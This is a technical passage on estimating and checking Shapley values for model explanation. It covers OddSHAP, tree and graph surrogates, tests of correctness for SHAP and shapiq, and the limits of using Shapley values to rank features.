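| both | 90 | 32.5 | 57.5 |

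Cough adds 35 to the odd part in either order. It adds −10 or +10 to the even part, depending on the order, which averages to zero. All the sampling error in the earlier example therefore came from the even part, which always averages out and so has no effect on the Shapley values. With three-way interactions, the odd part also varies between orders, so some sampling error remains.

Practitioners had long known that it helps to evaluate every sampled coalition together with its complement. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved that this helps because, in a regression, such pairs separate the odd part of the value function from the even part. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part. It first fits boosted trees to the paired samples and picks out their largest odd parity terms, meaning those that involve an odd number of features,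 as ProxySPEX would. It then runs a KernelSHAP-style regression on those terms and the single features, using about one term for every ten evaluations. If there are fewer than ten evaluations per feature, it returns the trees' own Shapley values.

They tested 11 estimators on eight games with about 100 evaluations per feature. These are mean squared errors for five of the games:

| Game | Features | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | Trees, uncorrected | Trees, corrected | OddSHAP |
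|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, text | 14 | 6.2 × 10^−4 | 7.7 × 10^−5 | 3.6 × 10^−4 | 3.1 × 10^−5 | 4.6 × 10^−5 |
| Vision transformer, images | 16 | 1.2 × 10^−4 | 3.5 × 10^−5 | 4.6 × 10^−5 | 1.0 × 10^−5 | 1.3 × 10^−5 |
| Cancer | 30 | 1.1 × 10^−4 | 3.2 × 10^−5 | 4.2 × 10^−4 | 3.0 × 10^−4 | 4.2 × 10^−6 |
| NHANES, health survey | 79 | 3.5 × 10^−3 | 6.2 × 10^−4 | 7.0 × 10^−4 | 2.4 × 10^−4 | 5.8 × 10^−5 |
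| Crime | 101 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 5.3 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Errors are comparable only within a row, because the games have different scales. The correction reduced the trees' error on all eight games. Without it, trees were worse than plain permutation sampling on Cancer and Crime, so there is good reason to apply it for single-feature values. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, followed by corrected trees at 2.6, but corrected trees were slightly better than OddSHAP on the two neural networks in the table.

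Six of the eight games are based on XGBoost models, which have exact algorithms and so don't need an estimator. The other two are based on neural networks with 14 and 16 features, few enough to enumerate every subset. Estimators are meant for large neural networks, where no exact values are available to measure their errors against.

### Surrogates shaped like the input

Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, explain models that take graphs, such as molecules, as input. Their surrogate has the same shape as the graph. Each node has a small array of numbers, and the arrays are linked by summing over shared indices along the edges, like a tensor train with branches. The size of the shared indices limits how much interaction the surrogate can represent between distant parts of the graph. The method fits the arrays to sampled coalitions, then computes the surrogate's Shapley values exactly,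 using the integral over p from the quadrature algorithms.

They also proved that for any surrogate f within ε of v on every coalition, each Shapley value is off by at most 2ε. A marginal contribution is the difference of two coalition values, each off by at most ε, and averaging marginal contributions can't increase the maximum error. In the Model B example, ε is 5 and the surrogate's Shapley values are off by 2.5. But the bound requires the largest error over all coalitions, and a test sample can miss the coalition where it occurs.

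On Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, the surrogate's values had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 with the exact ones for graphs with at most 20 nodes, compared with 0.45 for the sampling method GraphSVX. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so values exactly double the correct ones would still score 1. To reach a similarity of 0.95, TN-SHAP-G needed 10 to 100 times fewer model runs than permutation sampling and SHAP-IQ, another sampling method.

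The surrogate was slower than GraphSHAP-IQ, the exact algorithm for graph neural networks. On 20 small molecules, one explanation took 198 seconds with the surrogate and 12 seconds with GraphSHAP-IQ. The surrogate was faster on most of the molecules only when there were 50 or more requests about the same molecule. It is therefore best suited to graph models that GraphSHAP-IQ can't handle.

### Choosing the next coalition

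The estimators above use sampling schemes fixed in advance. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead fits a Gaussian process, a surrogate that also gives the uncertainty of its predictions. It then evaluates the coalition that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. This uses evaluations efficiently, but refitting the surrogate after each one can take hours or days in total.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts this extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634, partly by modelling only the odd part of the game. At equal total time, its method had a lower average error than the best fixed schemes if one evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. For models that run in a millisecond, evaluating more coalitions is probably a better use of the time.

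Known structure can also guide which coalitions to evaluate. For causal graphs, *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* describes an estimator that never evaluates two coalitions with the same effect. Its result is exact once it has evaluated one coalition for each distinct effect.

### A tree fitted to the model's predictions

An older approach trains a tree model on the black box's predictions for ordinary rows of data and then runs TreeSHAP on the tree model. Wettenstein and colleagues list several recent projects that do this. The Shapley values are exact for the tree model, but they can be wrong for the black box. Unlike the corrected estimators, this approach doesn't correct for the difference between the two models.

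A surrogate can match every prediction in the data and still give the wrong Shapley values. In the earlier example, the model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two are always equal in the data. A tree that splits only on x₂ reproduces every prediction, but for the input (1, 1) its interventional values are 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, whereas the model's are 1/2 and 0. A surrogate fitted to coalition values would avoid this error because its training data include the model's output when x₁ and x₂ differ.

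*ShapShift* (2026) explains why a model's predictions shift. For models that aren't trees, it uses a fitted tree, chooses the splits to reduce the percentage left unexplained, and reports that percentage. Readers should expect at least this figure from this kind of explanation.

### Sampling when an exact method exists

Sampling is still the better choice for some tree ensembles, such as forests of very large trees whose paths have many distinct features. Pattern tables are impractical for these forests, and the pairwise algorithm may visit every node for each background row, which is up to 200,000 nodes in a tree with 100,000 leaves. If the data have 20 features and the tree is 30 levels deep, one random order takes 21 runs of at most 30 splits, or at most 630 steps. Sampling can therefore evaluate up to about 300 random orders with the same amount of work, and each order can use a different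 background row.

A very large background is a weaker reason to sample orders. If the trees are shallow, the pattern-counting methods can use every background row. Otherwise, we can sample rows and still compute exact values for each one. Sampling orders as well adds noise. In the correlated Cough and Fever data, Cough's exact baseline values have a variance of 969 across the rows, while its contributions in random orders against random rows have a variance of 1,609. The exact calculation therefore needs about 60% as many rows for the same precision. Random orders are worth using if each one takes much less time than an exact pass through the trees.

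Sampling is most useful when no fast exact algorithm exists for the output scale, such as the probability from a boosted classifier with 200 features. The model runs quickly, so sampling thousands of random orders is practical. A feature can't change a probability by more than 1, so the standard deviation of its contributions is at most 1, and 10,000 orders give a standard error of at most one percentage point. Usually far fewer are enough. In the earlier logistic regression, Cough adds 22 or 38 percentage points, depending on the order. The standard deviation is 8 points, so about 64 orders give a standard error of one point.

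## Checking that computed values are exact

An exact algorithm has no sampling error, but an implementation can still return wrong numbers. It may contain a bug, or it may compute the values of a different game from the one the user intended. The five tests below start with the quickest, and none is enough alone.

### Add up the values

One can check the Shapley values by converting them to double precision, summing them with the base value v(∅), and subtracting the model's output on the same scale. Dividing the gap by the largest number involved, which may be the prediction, the base value or a single Shapley value, gives a relative error.

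If the code works in double precision throughout, a relative gap of up to about 10^−12 is rounding error, even with thousands of trees. XGBoost returns single-precision values, for which Wettenstein and colleagues put the noise floor at roughly 10^−7. Summing over 1,000 trees in single precision can raise this to about 6 × 10^−5 at worst, though errors of opposite sign usually cancel and keep it closer to 10^−6. A relative gap above 10^−3 points to a bug or an unstable algorithm, such as the older TreeSHAP on very deep trees.

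Gaps of intermediate size need a second run in double precision, which shrinks rounding errors but not errors caused by bugs. A small gap can still come from a bug. If one tree in a 1,000-tree model sends a row to the wrong leaf, the log-odds may change by only a few thousandths.

The rows with a gap often reveal the cause:

| Where the gap appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Same gap on every row | wrong base value, or a base value counted twice |
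| Only rows with missing values or certain categories | the explainer follows a different branch from the model |
| Only rows with a value on a threshold | "less than" confused with "at most", or mixed precision |
| Larger gaps for deeper trees | rounding errors that the algorithm magnifies |
| Large gaps on most rows of a classifier | log-odds compared with probabilities |

XGBoost's and LightGBM's own functions append the base value as an extra last column, so it is easy to count it twice.

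This test can't show whether the values come from the intended game. In the correlated Cough and Fever data, the path-dependent, interventional and conditional games all divide the same 53 points, so the values from any of them pass. Giving all 53 to Cough would also pass. Sarpong and Commey describe the check as trivial for any method that has efficiency as an axiom.

SHAP runs the check by default, but only when it explains the model's raw output. Other packages may switch the check off. EconML, a library for estimating causal effects, does so deliberately, and jcreinhold (2024) proposed a fix after a renamed class in SHAP 0.43.0 stopped EconML's setting from working. Anyone who gets SHAP values through another package should check their sum separately.

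### Use a tree with known answers

The correlated Cough and Fever data can serve as a test case. If the symptoms were independent, every game would give 35 and 30, so the test could catch arithmetic errors but not the use of the wrong game.

```python
import numpy as np, shap
from sklearn.tree import DecisionTreeRegressor

rows = [[1., 1.], [1., 0.], [0., 1.], [0., 0.]]
X = np.repeat(rows, [40, 10, 10, 40], axis=0)
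y = 10 * X[:, 0] + 80 * X[:, 0] * X[:, 1]
tree = DecisionTreeRegressor(random_state=0).fit(X, y)
x = np.array([[1., 1.]])

print(shap.TreeExplainer(tree).shap_values(x))          # 41, 12
print(shap.TreeExplainer(tree, data=X).shap_values(x))  # 29, 24

everyone = shap.maskers.Independent(X, max_samples=len(X))
print(shap.explainers.Exact(tree.predict, everyone)(x).values)  # 29, 24
```

The training algorithm puts Cough at the root because that split leaves less variance. The last line enumerates the coalitions and needs only the model's prediction function. The numbers identify the method:

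| Cough | Fever | What produced them |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 12 | path-dependent game |
| 29 | 24 | interventional game with all 100 rows |
| 27.5 | 25.5 | conditional game |
| 37 | 16 | Saabas's heuristic |
| 24 | 29 | interventional game with the column labels swapped |

Multiplying the row counts by ten tests whether a program uses the whole background. The interventional values should still be exactly 29 and 24. A program that samples 100 of the 1,000 rows at random will usually be off by a few points, and one that takes only the first 100 rows will return 0 and 0 because those rows all have both symptoms.

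This tree is too simple to catch every error, so a fuller test also needs ensembles, paths that split on the same feature twice, missing values, categorical features and inputs exactly on a threshold. The `expvalue` function from the TreeSHAP section can enumerate path-dependent values for such trees, but if it reads the tree through the same loading code as the fast algorithm, a loading error will affect both.

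### Look for values that should be zero

A feature that no tree splits on should get a value of zero in the baseline, interventional and path-dependent games. Any other value suggests that the columns are out of order. The efficiency test can't detect this error because relabelling features doesn't change the sum of their values.

Another useful test includes a feature that the trees split on but that doesn't affect the output. Suppose a tree returns 100 for anyone with a cough and 0 for everyone else, and we explain its prediction for a person with a cough and a fever. Cough gets 50 and Fever gets 0. If we add a new root that tests Fever and put a copy of the old tree under each branch, every prediction stays the same. With the correlated data, however, the path-dependent values become 35 for Cough and 15 for Fever, while the interventional values stay at 50 and 0.

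A nonzero value for a feature the model ignores isn't always a bug, because the conditional game correctly gives credit to such a feature if it carries information about another. A zero can also be misleading if the background data contains no row with a rare value. The test doesn't check the features that do affect the output.

### Compare two implementations

Comparing two programs can't reveal bugs in code they share. SHAP passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost, so comparing their results is not an independent check. shapiq has its own double-precision implementation of the quadrature method. SHAP's sample Python code uses the older recursion in double precision, so it provides a more independent check for shallow trees.

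The strongest check for interventional values compares the fast algorithm with a brute-force calculation that uses only the model's own prediction function. Suppose a model has 300 features and a background row differs from the input x in only ten of them. The other 290 features are null players, with Shapley values of zero, so 2^10 = 1,024 runs of the prediction function give the exact Shapley values. The fast algorithm should return the same numbers when that row is its whole background. Repeating this with different sets of ten features, including sets with categorical features and missing values, can cover every feature.

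Agreement between two programs shows that they compute Shapley values for the same game, but not that it is the intended one. In the notebook *Exact explainers*, SHAP and FastTreeSHAP agree perfectly on the values for the path-dependent game, but enumeration against the training data gives different values.

### Rebuild the tree

The same notebook includes two trees that give the same output for every input. The data have two yes/no features, with 400 rows where both are "no", 100 for each mixed case and 400 where both are "yes". The output is 50 times the number of "yes" answers. Changing only the random seed makes scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, put a different feature at the root. For the input with two "yes" answers, SHAP's tree explainer without a background gives the two features 32.5 and 17.5 for one tree and the reverse for the other. Enumeration gives each feature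 25 for both trees. The base value is 50 in every case.

If the values change between equivalent trees, the game depends on the tree's structure. If they don't, the game may be interventional or conditional, since both give 25 and 25 here. The path-dependent game would also give equal values if the features were independent. The test would miss a bug that affects both trees in the same way.

Sarpong and Commey's comparison of methods marks TreeSHAP as implementation-invariant. That is true of interventional TreeSHAP, but this pair of trees is a counterexample for the path-dependent version.

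### Which game the software computes

SHAP 0.47.0, released on March 5, 2025, introduced the "auto" setting described earlier. With this setting, passing a background is enough to get interventional values. In shapiq, the user also has to change the `mode` argument, according to its September 2026 documentation. The prediction functions built into XGBoost and LightGBM take no background and always compute path-dependent values.

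LightGBM defines the cover used to weight branches as the row count, while XGBoost defines it as the sum of the loss function's second derivatives. The two definitions agree for squared error, but with logistic loss, a row that the model scores at 50% counts about 25 times as much as one that it scores at 99%. The same classification tree can therefore have different path-dependent values in the two libraries.

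### Backgrounds cut to 100 rows

SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows, but the tree explainer cuts larger tables to 100 rows by default. The SHAP developer CloseChoice proposed a visible warning in *improve transparency concerning background samples* (2024). A reviewer preferred a quieter message because the cut happens in most runs. In the same discussion, a user reported that the tree explainer kept reducing the background whatever they tried.

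According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released May 28, 2026, logs an INFO-level message when this happens. Python hides such messages by default, so most users still won't see it. Nadel and Wettenstein wrote that SHAP keeps the first 100 rows, but code quoted in the 2024 discussion draws a sample. The test with 1,000 rows shows which of the two an installed version does.

To use all the rows, you can pass a masker with a higher limit, as the code above does for the enumerating explainer. You can then check the length of the explainer's `data` attribute. The efficiency test won't detect dropped rows, because SHAP computes the base value from the same 100 rows. Comparing the base value with the mean prediction over the full background usually detects them. For the Cough and Fever model, that mean is 37, and a base value from 100 random rows has a standard error of about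 4.

### Probabilities that aren't Shapley values

SHAP can return values that sum to a probability if the user sets `model_output="probability"`, which works only with the interventional game. For a boosted classifier, these aren't the exact Shapley values of the probability, because SHAP computes the log-odds values for each background row and multiplies them all by the same factor so that they add up to the change in probability.

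For the earlier logistic regression, the two methods divide the rise in probability differently:

| Method | Cough | Fever | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled log-odds values | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| Exact values of the probability | 0.301 | 0.532 | 0.833 |

Only enumeration would reveal the difference, because both rows have the right sum. A scikit-learn random forest doesn't have this problem, because its probability is the average of the class shares stored in its trees.

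Users can also select the wrong class. Before version 0.45.0 (March 8, 2024), SHAP returned a list of arrays for models with several outputs, and `shap_values[1]` selected the second class. It now returns a single array, so the same expression selects the second row of data. For classifiers, shapiq explains class 1 by default, which is easy to overlook when there are three or more classes.

### Base values, categories and missing values

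The path-dependent base value is weighted by cover, so it may differ from the mean prediction, especially for an XGBoost classifier. An unexpected base value is therefore sometimes correct, but the base value has also been a common source of bugs. A tutorial for Alibi, a library that wraps SHAP, describes a 0.5 offset that SHAP added and rows that failed the efficiency test.

A difference in precision can make a program follow the wrong branch. XGBoost converts inputs to single precision, in which 0.1 becomes about 0.1000000015. If a threshold is also 0.1, the two values are equal and XGBoost sends the row right, because it sends a row left only when the input is less than the threshold. Code that keeps the input in double precision compares 0.1 with 0.1000000015 and sends the row left. The resulting error is the difference between two leaf values, which is far larger than a rounding error.

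Release notes from SHAP, XGBoost's *3.1.3 Patch Release (Jan 08 2026)* (2026), shapiq's *Releases* and shapiq's *Changelog* (2025) give dates or versions for many fixes:

| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| shapiq 1.1.0 | after June 2024 | fixed wrong base values for XGBoost models |
| SHAP 0.47.1 | March 22, 2025 | fixed wrong values for missing data with new scikit-learn versions, and false alarms in the additivity check |
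| SHAP 0.49.0 | October 14, 2025 | added categorical splits to the C++ code |
| XGBoost 3.1.1 | October 22, 2025 | fixed SHAP's class index when each class has its own intercept |
| shapiq 1.4.1 | November 10, 2025 | fixed the base value in ProxySPEX |
| SHAP 0.51.0 | March 4, 2026 | fixed path-dependent results that were "not a number" with small backgrounds |
| SHAP 0.52.0 | May 28, 2026 | on GPUs, fixed the branch for missing values and the intercepts of multi-class models |

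In spring 2026, shapiq (2026) also fixed its interventional game for multi-class LightGBM models.

Categorical splits are becoming more common because XGBoost 3.3.0 enabled them by default in June 2026, but support for them still varies. SHAP's GPU explainer raises an error for XGBoost models with categories, and shapiq requires CatBoost's categories to be integers. Seldon, which develops Alibi, warns that Alibi's SHAP wrapper doesn't accept raw text categories for LightGBM or CatBoost. Raising an error is safer than treating category codes as ordinary numbers, which would send some rows to the wrong leaves.

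### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline or if they present the result as the one correct answer. Reporting the baseline also lets others reproduce the numbers. In SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function*, a model predicts survival for anyone who is young or female. With the training set as background, a young boy gets a negative value for not being female. With a background of only older men, that value would be zero, because everyone in the background is also male.

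A reproducible report should include:

- the game, along with the setting that selected it
- the background rows or a way to recreate them, including how many the program actually used
- the output scale and the class, and whether probability values are exact or rescaled
- the base value and the largest efficiency gap
- the versions of both the explaining library and the model library, because one may call the other
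- the algorithm, its numerical precision and any error tolerance
- the model file and the number of trees used, which early stopping can change
- any columns that the program combined into one feature

An error tolerance like the one Mohammadi and colleagues guarantee does not cover rounding or the choice of background rows. The standard error from the background sample therefore needs to be reported separately, and it is often the largest error.

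A short statement can cover most of this: "We computed interventional Shapley values of the log-odds for class 1 against all 1,000 rows of a random training sample (seed 7, file attached). We used SHAP 0.52.0 and XGBoost 3.4.1, with all 400 trees. The base value was −1.37, the largest gap was 2 × 10^−6, and the output was in single precision."

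## Using exact values to rank and select features

People who compute Shapley values usually then rank the features by them. For example, a lender reports the top few features as reasons for refusing a loan, and a data scientist drops the lowest-ranked ones. Even if every value is exact, the ranking can be a poor guide to which features to report or keep.

### Scoring a ranking

Two common tests score a ranking with the game itself. The insertion test starts with every feature missing, adds them from the top of the ranking down, and averages v over the coalitions it passes through. The deletion test starts with every feature present and removes them from the top:

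$$\text{Ins} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} v(\text{top } k), \qquad \text{Del} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} v(\text{bottom } k).$$

When the aim is to find the features that raise a prediction, a good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. In Model B with independent symptoms, ranking Cough first gives (50 + 90)/2 = 70 for insertion and (45 + 90)/2 = 67.5 for deletion. Ranking Fever first swaps the two scores, so the Shapley order, which puts Cough first, does better on both.

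With three features, the tests can give different results. Suppose a risk score adds 60 points if at least one of two blood tests is positive and 20 points for smoking. A smoker with two positive tests scores 80, against a baseline of 0. The Shapley values for this score are 30 for each blood test and 20 for smoking.

| Ranking | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| test 1, test 2, smoking | 66.7 | 60 |
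| test 1, smoking, test 2 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

The Shapley order is the best for deletion because the score stays high until both tests are removed. It is a bad way to pick two features because the two tests together give only 60, while one test and smoking give the full 80.

Li and colleagues saw the same conflict on real data. They compared Beta Shapley values, a family that includes the Shapley value and whose members weight coalition sizes differently. The member with the best insertion score often didn't have the best deletion score.

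### Identical values, opposite comparisons

To combine the two tests, Li and colleagues look for the set S that maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(v(S) - v(\bar S)\right).$$

This is the odd part of the game from the section on sampling. It determines the Shapley values but can't be recovered from them, because with 20 features it has 524,288 independent numbers and there are only 20 Shapley values.

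These two games have the same Shapley values, 30 for A, 20 for B and 10 for C:

| Present features | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 30 | 45 |
| B | 20 | 35 |
| C | 10 | 25 |
| A and B | 50 | 35 |
| A and C | 40 | 25 |
| B and C | 30 | 15 |
| all | 60 | 60 |

Adding B to A raises the output from 30 to 50 in Game 1 and lowers it from 45 to 35 in Game 2. On the combined objective, {A, B} scores 20 and {A} scores 0 in Game 1, while {A, B} scores 5 and {A} scores 15 in Game 2. The Shapley values 30, 20 and 10 are therefore not enough to determine which set is better.

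Li and colleagues proved that every attribution method linear in the game has this problem if there are more than three features. Their result covers any test that uses the M attributions to predict which of two sets scores higher. The test is measured by the sum of its worst-case probability of being right when the first set is better and its worst-case probability of being right when it isn't. A coin flip gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. For any linear method, there are two sets for which no test gets more than 1. The proof uses two games with identical attributions and opposite answers, as in the table. Because the attributions are identical, a test has the same probability of choosing the first set in both games, so any increase in its accuracy on one game lowers its accuracy on the other by the same amount.

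They also showed that the top k features by Shapley value are the best set of size k for the additive game that fits v most closely. For Game 2, that additive game is Game 1. The ranking misleads to the extent that interactions make v differ from its additive fit.

The theorem guarantees only that some comparisons fail, and most comparisons in a real model may be correct. It also matters little to someone comparing only two sets, who can decide between them by evaluating v for both sets and their complements.

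### TreeGrad-Ranker

Li and colleagues' alternative, TreeGrad-Ranker, optimises the combined objective directly. Searching all feature sets would be too slow, so the method gives each feature a probability of being present, starting at 1/2. It computes the rate at which the expected objective changes with each probability, moves the probabilities in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats. A feature's score is the average of its rates of change over all the steps.

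After one step the scores are the Banzhaf values. Later steps concentrate on coalitions near the set the search is approaching, so the scores are no longer linear in the game and the theorem doesn't apply. Null players still get zero, and interchangeable features get equal scores. Like Banzhaf values, the scores generally lack the efficiency property.

Each step takes two passes through every tree, so the 100 steps used in the main experiments take 200 passes. Exact Shapley values take five passes for paths with up to 10 distinct features. A variant with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step sizes, had nearly converged after 10 steps.

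The experiments covered nine public datasets, including Spambase with 57 features, MiniBooNE with 50 and philippine with 308. Li and colleagues trained one decision tree on each dataset and averaged the scores over 200 test inputs. The trees had depth limits from 10 to 50 and between 166 and 408,461 leaves. The baselines were the exact Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, eight other Beta Shapley values, a greedy search, and a stronger baseline that used the best Beta Shapley value for each input.

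TreeGrad-Ranker was clearly better on insertion and competitive on deletion. The abstract describes a significant improvement on both, which is more than the results section supports. The paper plots the results as curves without a table of scores, so the size of the gain is hard to state. Li and colleagues ran the same comparison on boosted models, but with only five trees each.

The comparison also favours the new method because TreeGrad-Ranker optimises nearly the same quantity that the tests measure, in the same path-dependent game. The method can't help with the blood tests, because that game has no interactions among three or more features. In such a game, the odd part is additive, the rates of change are constant, and the scores are the Shapley values, here 30, 30 and 20.

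### Credit for features that don't affect the decision

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raised a different objection, beginning with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They compare Shapley values with a logical notion of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at x's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any member were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

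The smallest example is in a paper by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. It has two independent features, each "yes" half the time:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | −0.5 |
| no | yes | 1.5 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

We explain the last row. Once feature 1 is "yes", the output is 1 and feature 2 makes no difference, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. (The paper treats outputs within 0.5 of each other as the same, but the example needs a smaller tolerance, because 1.5 would otherwise count as equal to 1.)

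The coalition values are 0.75 with no features, 1 with feature 1, 1.25 with feature 2 and 1 with both. Feature 1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25, the full difference between the values with both features and with none.

This example belongs to a family in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. If the first two outputs are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, feature 1 gets a score of 0 and feature 2 gets α, which can be arbitrarily large. The same paper constructs smooth regression models with the same fault, in response to critics who thought the earlier examples were rare or depended on treating class labels as numbers.

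Yes/no classifiers have the problem too. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) give a decision tree that outputs 1 if feature 1 is "no" and exactly one of the other three features is "yes". When all four features are "no", the output is 0, and the last three features alone guarantee it. Feature 1 is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 0.172, larger in absolute value than the −0.120 each of the others gets. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four up, there is a classifier and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value, possibly tied with another feature's.

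Marques-Silva and Huang checked how common this is across all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. An irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value for at least one input in 99.67% of the functions, outranks a relevant feature in 61.72%, and has the largest value of all in 1.90%. These percentages count a function even if the problem occurs for only one of its 16 inputs. Counted by input, an irrelevant feature has the largest value in 1,664 of 1,048,544 cases, or 0.16%, and outranks a relevant one in at most 10%. Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so the figures can't be used to predict a failure rate in practice.

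### A different question or a different game

An irrelevant feature isn't necessarily a null player. In the four-feature classifier, learning only that feature 1 is "no" doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8. Feature 1 correctly receives credit in the Shapley values for moving the expected output. But if this person changed feature 1 to "yes", the output would still be 0. Someone who wants to know what guaranteed a decision, or what could change it, needs the sufficient sets rather than a better estimate of the Shapley values.

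Marques-Silva and Huang concluded in 2023 that Shapley values for explainability were "fundamentally flawed". By 2024, with Létoffé, they blamed only the value function and proposed new ones. One defines v(S) as the probability that the output stays the same as x's, given the features in S. Another sets v(S) to 1 if S guarantees the same output and to 0 otherwise. These are the resulting Shapley values for the two examples:

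| Game | Two features: 1 and 2 | Four features: 1 and each other |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 0 and 0.25 | 0.172 and −0.120 |
| Probability of the same output | 0.5 and 0 | −0.172 and 0.120 |
| Guarantee of the same output | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0.333 |

The probability game fixes the problem in the first example but only flips the signs in the second. The guarantee game fixes both, and Létoffé and colleagues proved that it gives a feature a value of zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The baseline game does not solve the problem, because they found a similar counterexample for it.

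For a single tree, the probability game is easy to compute exactly. We replace each leaf's value with 1 if it matches the prediction and 0 otherwise, then run any of the earlier tree algorithms. Létoffé and colleagues applied the same idea through the SHAP library to six small trees from their earlier work. With the usual game, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs. With the probability game, this never happened. However, the trees came from a collection of known failures.

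For an ensemble, using the probability game means explaining a thresholded sum of trees, which Marzouk and colleagues proved hard. The guarantee game is NP-hard even for deterministic and decomposable circuits, whose ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time to compute. The values from both new games also don't depend on the size of a change in output. They would stay the same if the output of 1.5 in the first example were 1,000, which is a serious drawback for a regression model.

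### Following the prediction path

Campbell and colleagues raised a related objection, that path-dependent and interventional values for trees can give credit to a feature that appears only in branches x never enters. Their Eject game, described earlier, exits a tree at the first split on a missing feature and returns the prediction that node would make if it were a leaf. A feature that isn't on x's path is therefore always a null player.

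In the two-feature example, if the tree splits on feature 1 first, feature 1 gets 0.25 and feature 2 gets 0, as one would hope. A tree that computes the same function but splits on feature 2 first gives −0.125 to feature 1 and 0.375 to feature 2. The game also gives more credit to features near the root. For Model B with Cough at the root, v is 25 for Fever alone because the walk stops immediately. Cough then gets 45 points and Fever 20, compared with 35 and 30 from TreeSHAP.

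Campbell and colleagues trained a forest of 10,000 trees on 12,770 gene measurements to predict relapse-free survival after breast cancer surgery. For some patients, features that the forest never used in their predictions had TreeSHAP values as large as the average feature's. This shows how much the choice of game matters, but not which game is better. In a mortality model, trends across patients, such as lower risk with higher pulse pressure, were clearer in the TreeSHAP values than in the Eject values.

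The computation enumerates only the distinct features on x's path, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of those features. In simple Python implementations, TreeSHAP took 8.4 times as long as Eject on the health survey data, but Eject took 5.6 times as long as TreeSHAP on the gene data.

### Which failures exactness removes

An exact algorithm removes errors of computation. The others come from the game, or from reducing a game to one number per feature:

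| Problem | Source | Does exact computation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The order changes each time a sampler runs | computation | yes |
| The order changes with a new sample of background rows | the background | only with the full background |
| The order changes between equivalent trees | path-dependent or Eject game | no |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | the game | no |
| Two interchangeable tests take the top two places | the Shapley value | no |

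Changing the game can't fix the last problem if the two tests remain interchangeable, because the symmetry axiom requires them to have equal values. The remedy is to use the ranking only to make a shortlist, then evaluate subsets of the shortlist directly. Ten shortlisted features have 1,024 subsets, and for the path-dependent game each subset takes one call to `expvalue` per tree.

Choosing columns for a new model also requires retraining, because v(S) describes the existing model with some inputs missing, not a model trained on S alone. In the earlier example of two identical inputs, a model trained only on the ignored input would predict just as well, but we could learn that only by retraining.
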